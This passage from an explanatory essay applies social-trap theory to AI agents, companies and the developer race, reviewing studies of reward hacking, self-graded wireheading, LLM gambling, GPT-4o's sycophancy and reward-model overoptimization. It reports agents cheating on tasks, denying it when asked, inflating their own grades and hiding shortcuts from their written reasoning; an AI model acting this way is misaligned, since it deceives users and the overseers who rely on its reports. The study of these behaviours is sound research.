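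This could change if using the box led someone to switch the agent off. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 might be able to earn a reward of 0.8 per step from ordinary work forever, or 1 per step from the box until its owners notice and switch it off. The box is the better choice if they take at least 161 steps to notice. An agent that expects them to notice after 50 steps will keep working. An agent that wrongly believes nobody will ever notice may be in an ignorance trap, this time as judged by its own discounted reward.

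Hibbard proposes avoiding the problem by defining an agent's utility in terms of the world instead of its observations. The agent learns a model of its environment and then evaluates that environment's state. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he would not want a delusion that hid their real condition from him. An agent of this kind would lose something it cared about if it somehow got stuck in a delusion box.

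So the same act can be a success for one agent and a self-trap for another. It is hard to tell which case applies to a language model because nobody writes out a utility function for it. Engineers choose the reward, but researchers still disagree about what goals the trained model ends up with.

Africa and Ting also tried to produce wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. During training, each model wrote an answer and graded it between 0 and 1. In one condition, that grade was the model's reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward.

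The difference was greatest on summarising news articles. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure determined the reward, quality reached about 0.20. Some of the inflated grading was overconfidence, since models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on the reward. When the grade did affect the reward, they overrated them by 0.92. Training had literally reinforced high grades, so the model lost no reward for bad summaries, which would have been a problem for the people who had to read them.

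### How often current models cheat

The rate of reward hacking varies widely among current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

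| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Whatever leads agents to cheat is evidently stronger in some than in others. Google DeepMind alone has models with cheating rates of 8% and nearly 63%.

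Other tests from 2026 give different rates because they use different tasks and count different things. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games, so that software could detect every use of them. Across 12 models and four kinds of cheat, an average of 17.2% of runs included cheating. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and a model that rarely used one kind of cheat might often use another. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

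Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 somewhat older models on office-style work with data and files, and found that they cheated in between 0% and 13.9% of runs. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and had the same initial training on text, but developers relied much more on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect such a gap if reinforcement learning rewards some cheating.

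Thaman also removed opportunities to cheat. Cheating fell by 87.7%, and the models completed just as many tasks. The shortcuts had apparently saved some effort without helping the models complete more tasks.

### When cheating costs the agent its score

Cheating is more likely to hurt the agent itself if the rules punish it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts and had all 1,518 attempts checked for cheating. With the plain prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. With the strictest prompt, which listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated on some of the challenges they passed. Four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

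Cheating on a challenge seems to be a self-trap only if the agent could have earned the mark honestly. In that case it gets the answer now and, if the warning that cheating scores zero is true, loses the mark later. If the challenge is too hard for the agent, an honest attempt also scores zero. An agent with a 5% chance of solving the challenge and a 10% chance of cheating unnoticed has a higher expected score if it cheats, though it is still disobeying the instructions.

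Some evidence suggests that models cheat mostly on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated steadily more as the games got harder. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. So models that still cheated after Kouremetis's warning may have lost very little by doing so. A convincing example of a self-trap would be a challenge that a model solves honestly under one prompt and fails by cheating under another.

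In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult problems from real software projects, after removing every copy of the answers from the environment so that cheating could not succeed. Nearly every model still looked for the answers. Gui attributes this to training environments where the answers had been left accessible and the models had learned to look for them.

The agents' habit of searching seems more like a mistake than a trap. It continued after its reward had gone, as can happen with Platt's sliding reinforcer. But there repetition wears the reward down, whereas Gui removed this one all at once, without the models' knowledge. The search wasted the agents' time, but they typically began it after an honest attempt had stalled, so they probably gave up little, and nothing prevented them from going back to the problem.

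### Is reward hacking addictive?

Roth and colleagues write that "hacking is addictive" because a model that has hacked once will almost certainly hack again. If they are right, reward hacking is addictive like smoking, and the case for calling it a self-trap is much stronger.

The evidence comes from Wordle, a game in which the player has a few guesses to find a hidden word. Each agent played ten games in a row, remembered all the earlier ones, and could always cheat. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this 20 times. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this set-up. The agents that did cheat often took several games to start. After that they cheated in almost every game, at a rate well above the overall average.

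A difference of this kind can appear even if the first cheat has no influence on later ones. Suppose one agent cheats in every game of its 10 runs, and another never cheats in its 10 runs. The overall cheating rate is 50%, but the rate after an earlier cheat is 100%, because all the earlier cheats come from the runs where the agent always cheats. The real runs were not this simple, since cheating often began late. But an agent can't use a shortcut until it finds it, and after that the shortcut stays in its memory. Repeated use from then on doesn't by itself show addiction, just as we don't call people addicts for finding a quicker way to work and using it every day.

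The agent may also be copying its own past behaviour. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and after one cheat the context includes an example of cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on how seeing a cheat affects agents that work together. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when the record labelled it "accepted", and most still did when the label was "rejected". In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

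The label made a difference, so a cheat's apparent success does matter. But reward can't be the main explanation if most agents copy a cheat they can see has failed. An addict, by contrast, has had the reward many times. Vaid's agents mostly copied others, and agents might treat their own past actions differently, so Roth and colleagues' result could still involve some reinforcement through the context. One could test this by giving an agent a false record showing that its cheating in earlier games earned nothing.

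The more basic problem is that the agents in the Wordle experiment were never punished in a later game for cheating. They did have something to gain from it, since without cheating the three models won between 65% and 73% of games in the wider set that offered the same kind of cheat. In Platt's notation there is an RS+ and no RL−, so cheating is a good habit for the agent. A real test would add the missing loss. For example, the agent could lose points in the tenth game for each earlier cheat, and the researchers could see whether it keeps cheating after it has seen the deduction.

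In another experiment, Roth and colleagues told some agents that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. If the models strongly wanted to stay in use, they should have cheated more. The threat made very little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. The models may not have believed the threat. Still, the result gives no reason to think that an agent experiences the prospect of replacement as a loss, and so far there is little basis for a self-trap of that kind.

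### A slot machine with an adjustable bet

Gambling is a more promising case, because an agent that gambles loses the money in its own account. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $100 to play a slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. The models could stop at any time, and on average they would have kept the most money by not playing.

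Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model could choose any whole number of dollars from 5 to 100. Each model played 1,600 games of each type, with 32 different prompts. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets, depending on the model, and in 5% to 72% of games when they chose their own bets. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

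Larger bets would bankrupt more players, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison for three of the models with the same maximum bet in both versions of the game. One version required the maximum every round, and the other allowed any bet up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though they often bet less than the maximum. With a limit of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet only about $15 to $20 per round, but it played for 17 to 20 rounds. Its bets totaled between $255 and $400, for an expected loss of roughly $25 to $40.

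To find out which freedom did the damage, they gave Llama-3.1-8B one more choice at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The bet is always $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 and has to keep it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% |

Nearly all the increase came from letting the model change its bet after seeing the last result. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm happens when the model chooses a bet after a loss, which is when human gamblers try to win their money back. Part of the gap may instead come from fixed-bet games ending early, since someone who has lost $70 out of $100 can't bet another $70. In a similar comparison, many of the fixed-bet games never started because the model declined to bet. But the three-model comparison included a limit of $10,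 which makes early endings of this kind rare, and the effect was still there. Gemma-2-9B, the other model in the similar comparison, showed a much weaker effect, with bankruptcies rising from 1% to 15%.

The loss clearly belongs to the agent in this case. The money is its own within the game, and some of the prompts told it to finish with as much as possible. It is harder to say what reward draws it in. A slot machine pays random jackpots, which Platt mentions as a reliable reinforcer, but the models' parameters were fixed, so wins and losses could affect them only through the context. Nor did they respond as simple reinforcement predicts. After a win they bet a share of their balance that was 28% larger on average, which fits. After a loss they also bet a larger share, by 58%, although a punishment should have made them more cautious. (Some of this second increase is arithmetic. If a player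 with $100 loses $20 and then bets $20 again, the share rises from 20% to 25%.)

Chasing losses may be closer to a fence, because stopping makes the loss final while one more bet might recover it. For a person, accepting the loss hurts, and avoiding that pain is a kind of reward. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that a model has cravings or withdrawal symptoms. If a model has nothing like these, it isn't clear what makes it hard to leave, since it can stop after any round without penalty.

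A second experiment gives better evidence that the models were acting against their own standards. The models chose between a safe exit and three gambles, all of which lost money on average. When the prompt asked them to set a target and decide when to stop, the bankruptcy rate roughly doubled, from about 19% to 36%. The model raised its target during play in nearly half of these games, compared with 11% to 17% of games without such a prompt. This resembles a smoker who plans to quit tomorrow. Similar evidence was missing for reward hacking, where the models usually broke only the user's standard.

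Some of the behaviour may come from the models not calculating expected value. Telling them to maximise their final balance did not narrow the gap between fixed and chosen bets, but telling them to maximise expected value narrowed it for every model that had one. This fits an ignorance trap, or just a mistake, better than an addiction.

Alternatively, the models may have been imitating gamblers. Showing them an example game in which the player kept raising the bet made bankruptcy more common in only one of six comparisons, so they were probably not just following an example in the prompt. They could still have picked up the pattern from the human writing they were trained on. Lee and colleagues compared internal states from bold and cautious bets in the two models with public parameters. Adding the difference to a model's state made it bet more, and removing it made it bet less. This shows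 that the models have some internal tendency towards bold betting, but not where it came from or whether winning strengthens it.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a self-trap, though the lock-in is doubtful. It also involves six older models. All predate 2026, two are very small, and Lee and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. Better models might well not have this weakness, since it partly disappears when someone mentions expected value.

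### Throwing good money after bad

OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, behaved quite differently when its investments failed. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave it an adapted version of a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because one has already invested so much. The model played a financial executive who puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions and, five years later, divides another $20 million between them.

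In the original experiment, people spent most on the failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division less of the new money when it had made the choice itself ($4.65 million) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million). When its own choice did well, it gave that division $14.41 million. In another version, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it never supported the plan in 500 trials.

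This conflicts with the slot-machine results less directly than it might seem to. In the investment task, the model made one further decision after seeing five years of results, and it had a better division to move the money to. In the slot-machine task, the models could make up to dozens of decisions in a row, and their best option was to stop. Barkett and colleagues suspected that escalation might need longer involvement than a single decision allows. The experiments also used different models, so one can't tell whether the task or the model explains the difference.

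The model made less sensible decisions with another agent than it did alone. When two agents discussed the investment as equals, exchanging three rounds of messages before they decided, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one had the final say and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. In another version, a single agent played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, it put 69% of a $50 million budget into that division. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so supporting it may have been a sensible, if selfish, choice for that character.

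In the pairs of equals, both agents had the same aim, the company's future earnings, and neither gained at the other's expense, so this was not a group trap in Platt's typology. It makes more sense to treat each pair as one actor that damaged its own goal. Whether that was a self-trap depends on whether something rewarded the pair along the way. Agreement might have been the reward, since each message that supports the partner's plan brings the discussion closer to an end. To test this, researchers could ask both agents to write down their preferred split before they talk. If both would move the money, but they then agree to leave it where it is, something in the conversation must be drawing them in.

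## Self-traps in AI companies

A company can lose customers, money and its reputation, while an AI agent has little of its own to lose. A developer is in a self-trap if it harms itself by following its own short-term signals and would do so even without rivals. The best-documented candidate is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

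### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the trained model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

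Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings carry 20% of the weight, flattery changes the total by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.10, so training discourages it. If they carry 50%, the change is +0.05, so training reinforces it. Above 40%, training reinforces flattery even if nobody decided to reward it.

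The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the test users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well.

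The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away about absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

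OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but it dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### The costs that came later

Some users suffered far worse than silly compliments. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

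According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other things. Eight states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users and made them dependent.

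The claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and they cover much more than four days in April. One teenager who died that month had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. The lawsuits are therefore better evidence of the risks of a flattering chatbot than of the harm caused by this release.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) explained that it brought GPT-4o back after some paying subscribers asked for it. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

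### Delay or ignorance?

The immediate reward is easy to identify because OpenAI measured it before the launch. It is less clear that OpenAI itself bore the later loss, because the worst harm fell on users. Harm to users counts as defeating the company's goals only if separate evidence shows that the company was trying to avoid it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is some evidence of this because it explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company also suffered directly from the embarrassment of the reversal and later from the lawsuits.

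In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This fits Platt's delay trap. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a compliment but may not discover for weeks that the advice was bad, so by training on those ratings, OpenAI adopted its users' bias toward immediate rewards.

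But the backlash took only about two days, so delay can't be the main reason OpenAI failed to see it coming. Platt's ignorance trap fits better, because OpenAI's tests didn't measure what would go wrong. Delay better explains the legal costs, which came months later, too late for any short launch test to record.

OpenAI was only partly ignorant, and seems to have been more like a smoker who has glanced at the warning on the packet than like Platt's fish. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, although it maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and had studied the risks of companion chatbots in 2020, said that some harm to users "was not only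 foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI was stuck. It started withdrawing the update four days after the release began, so the update by itself looks more like a mistake than a trap.

The wider habit of tuning ChatGPT to please its users was much harder to give up. Reverting to a version older than March's would have made ChatGPT worse at maths and coding, and keeping GPT-4o out of ChatGPT would have upset subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Each step away from flattery had an immediate drawback, much as each attempt to stop smoking does.

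Turley also cited competitive pressure, so rivals probably made the habit harder to break. But even a company with no competitors could have mistaken a thumbs-up for a good answer and angered its users by training on it.

### When the score stops tracking quality

No company can have experts judge millions of answers, so developers optimise a substitute, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer optimises a reward model too hard. They replaced human judges with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised answers against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose,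 levelled off and then fell.

In the simplest version, a model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true score then roughly followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for this method is about ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The constant α gives the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it changes like this:

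| Answers to choose from | d | True score, relative to a single answer | Rate of gain from further selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell, but did not remove the problem.

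The last column of the table shows the same action bringing less and less benefit and eventually doing harm. For a developer who watches only the reward model, this is an ignorance trap, because the score goes up at every step. It becomes one of Platt's sliding reinforcers only if the company also receives something that follows true quality, such as subscription renewals, and keeps optimising as that declines. The company would then experience the shrinking reward, as a drug addict can feel that the pleasure has gone.

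Recent evidence shows more clearly that scores can fail to reflect quality than that the reward shrinks with repetition. Africa and Ting's self-graded summaries are an example of the first, but no company was relying on them. An example from a company is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025, when Meta advertised the Maverick model's second place on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta got some quick publicity and then some embarrassment, but a single episode can't show a reward shrinking with repetition.

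Usage can also be a misleading measure of whether a product helps people. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use hurt them, because lonely people may use chatbots more, but it makes very heavy use a poor sign that the product is helping.

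A convincing case of a sliding reinforcer would need figures from several releases showing that a developer worked harder to raise a score while each improvement brought less benefit. OpenAI's updates in early 2025 instead increased usage, and then the April version caused a sudden backlash.

Training on a model's written reasoning can also mislead a developer. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which the model began to mention shortcuts less often but took a larger share of them without saying so.

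### Is a company one actor?

In a company, the people who enjoy a reward may not be the ones who bear its later consequences. At OpenAI, the product team tracked how often users came back, while a team called Model Behavior judged ChatGPT's tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the performance metrics outweighed Model Behavior's doubts. If one team gets the credit for growth and the whole company pays for the lawsuits, then in Platt's notation the team has RP+ and the company has RG−, which is a group trap inside the firm.

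The model's flattery could fit either of two traps Platt describes, the commons or the missing hero. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each harmless alone, together made the model flatter users. That would resemble the commons, where no single cow ruins the pasture. But the New York Times reports that OpenAI's teams found one main cause, the heavy weight given to conversations that users had liked. If removing that would have been enough, one determined person might have prevented the problem by delaying the launch, which is closer to the missing hero.

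Either version needs evidence that the teams had different incentives. So far there is evidence only that they disagreed, and people with the same incentives can disagree about whether a product is ready. Nobody has shown that the product team's pay depended on daily users, or that anyone in Model Behavior would have suffered for objecting more loudly.

Even if the teams' incentives did differ, the company could still be in a self-trap, because the type of trap depends on which actor one considers. Platt lists organisations among the things that get trapped, and he analyses a street gang both as individuals and as a group. Its members reward one another for slashing tyres, while conflict with other gangs keeps the gang as a whole going. A single person can also be divided into parts with different rewards. Platt describes taste buds that get an immediate reward from cookies, while the "higher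 cortex" has to put the cookies in the refrigerator. If such a division ruled out a self-trap, overeating would not be one either.

This reply keeps the self-trap, but it makes the typology less informative. The GPT-4o update can't be classified until someone chooses the actor, and Platt gives no rule for choosing. Someone could classify this one event as a self-trap, a missing-hero trap and a commons trap, and count it as three successes for the typology.

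The choice also affects what should be done. If the whole company was short-sighted, longer tests should help. If the company put one team's numbers ahead of another team's warning, giving the team that raised the warning the power to stop a launch may help more than longer tests. OpenAI promised measures of both kinds, saying it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

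One way to choose the level of analysis is to ask whether the people who approved the launch would have decided differently if they had personally borne the company's whole loss. If so, the important conflict was inside the firm. If they would have launched anyway because they didn't foresee the loss, treating the company as one actor leaves out little that matters. The April update is probably the second case. OpenAI reversed it within days of seeing how users reacted, which suggests that its leaders had misjudged the risk rather than knowingly left their colleagues to bear it.

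## The race between developers as a group trap

A race between AI developers needs at least two companies, each of which speeds up partly because the others might, whereas OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to flatter people even if it had been the only AI company. If the racing companies all end up worse off than they would have been at a slower pace, the race is a group trap. It would belong to Platt's commons class, along with Hardin's overgrazed pasture.

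People often call such a race a coordination failure because restraint takes coordination. A company can speed up on its own by hiring more engineers or cutting a month of testing, but if it slows down alone, it may fall behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, point out that companies could agree on an acceptable level of safety work and still compete on research.

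### When speeding up is a trap

Suppose there are N developers. Speeding up brings a gain of g to the developer that does it, and costs every developer h, itself included. The cost might be a higher chance of an accident that ruins the whole industry. A developer that speeds up alone ends up with g − h. If all of them speed up, each ends up with g − Nh. The race is a group trap if the first number is positive and the second negative:

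h < g < Nh

With five developers, a gain of 3 and a cost of 1, the results for any one of them look like this:

| Other developers that speed up | Result of holding back | Result of speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

Speeding up leaves a developer better off by 2, whatever the others do. Yet when all five speed up, each loses 2, whereas each would have had 0 if none had sped up. Dawes's poker chip game has the same form, with N = 3, g = 2 and h = 1.

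If g were 6, all five developers could race and each would still gain 1 overall, so there would be no trap. If g were 0.5, a developer would lose by speeding up even if nobody else did. Racing would then be a mistake, or a self-trap if the developer got some reward before the loss.

The inequality covers only what happens to the developers. If g is 6 and the public loses 100 from the race, the developers are not in a trap, but the race is still a disaster. A trap can also benefit people outside it, as in Askell and colleagues' example of a price war, where the companies all lose but their customers get cheaper goods. Showing that the AI race is a trap for developers would therefore not show that it is bad for everyone else, or vice versa.

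### Who thinks which

Nobody can measure g and h for advanced AI, so people decide where the race falls based on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think the winner would gain.

Some writers put the gain below h. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a developer that agreed with the title would have no reason to build superintelligence, whatever its rivals did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the milder argument that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

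Askell and colleagues describe the middle region. They believe that many AI companies would like to build safer systems than competition allows, but that each has a reason to cut its safety work when others do. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't keep cutting safety to compete with each other. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. These pressures lower g in the inequality.

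Others think racing would be good even if everyone did it, which would make g greater than Nh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the arguments for this view before they criticise it. If safe AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Slowing down may not add much safety either, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and can also use them as assistants.

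They reply that a race leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which helps little if nobody is willing to stop when it is. Some of the work is political, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement with China, and better models may not speed that up much.

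A fourth group says racing is necessary, whether or not it is good. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should get to AGI before authoritarian states. This argument fits the second view as well as the third. In the table above, a developer whose four rivals are racing loses 4 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it is right that it has to race, and all five developers are still in a trap.

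In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered another version of the argument from necessity, in which a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety when the dangerous moment came. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this because China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead, and because they see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety.

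### What the race models add

The inequality treats speeding up as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each instead chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and sets a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

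Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than another team's victory, so it gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when these are equal, at s = μ/(en). (If μ is at least en, they never start.) With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% probability of disaster, and five teams settle at 0.2, which gives 80%.

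The race is a group trap because it leaves every team worse off by its own standard. If five teams all chose complete safety, each would have a one-in-five chance of winning a working AI, for an expected value of 0.2. After they all cut safety in a race to the bottom, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but the AI works only one time in five, so the expected value falls to 0.04.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information usually makes things worse. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

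| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone knows the ranking, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. AI companies publish their benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone knows the ranking.

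Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous in this model, but it can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model also assumes a single finish line, which may not exist. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that in many industries latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first isn't worth much, developers have less reason to cut corners.

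Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, looked at how far away the finish line is. In their simulations, careful developers work at normal speed, and reckless ones work v times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster, with probability p. Players copy strategies that do well. When the prize is close, there are three possibilities:

- If p is below 1 − 1/v, everyone is better off if everyone rushes, because the prize comes soon enough to make up for the risk.
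- If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), careful developers take over.
- In between, everyone would be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads.

For developers that can go 1.5 times as fast by being reckless, the middle range runs from 33% to 78%. The three ranges roughly match the three regions of the inequality, in reverse order of risk. With more than two teams in the race, the middle range gets wider because at least one of them is more likely to rush.

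Han and colleagues also included a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. In a long race with a 75% risk of disaster, this strategy helps keep the share of reckless developers at 20% or less. In a short race with the same risk, 81% of developers are reckless, because a reckless rival's head start decides the race before the conditional developer can react. If Han and colleagues are right, telling everyone that AGI is near could itself make developers less careful.

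### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In every version of the inequality so far, a developer that speeds up alone benefits, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the wrong model, at least for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence.

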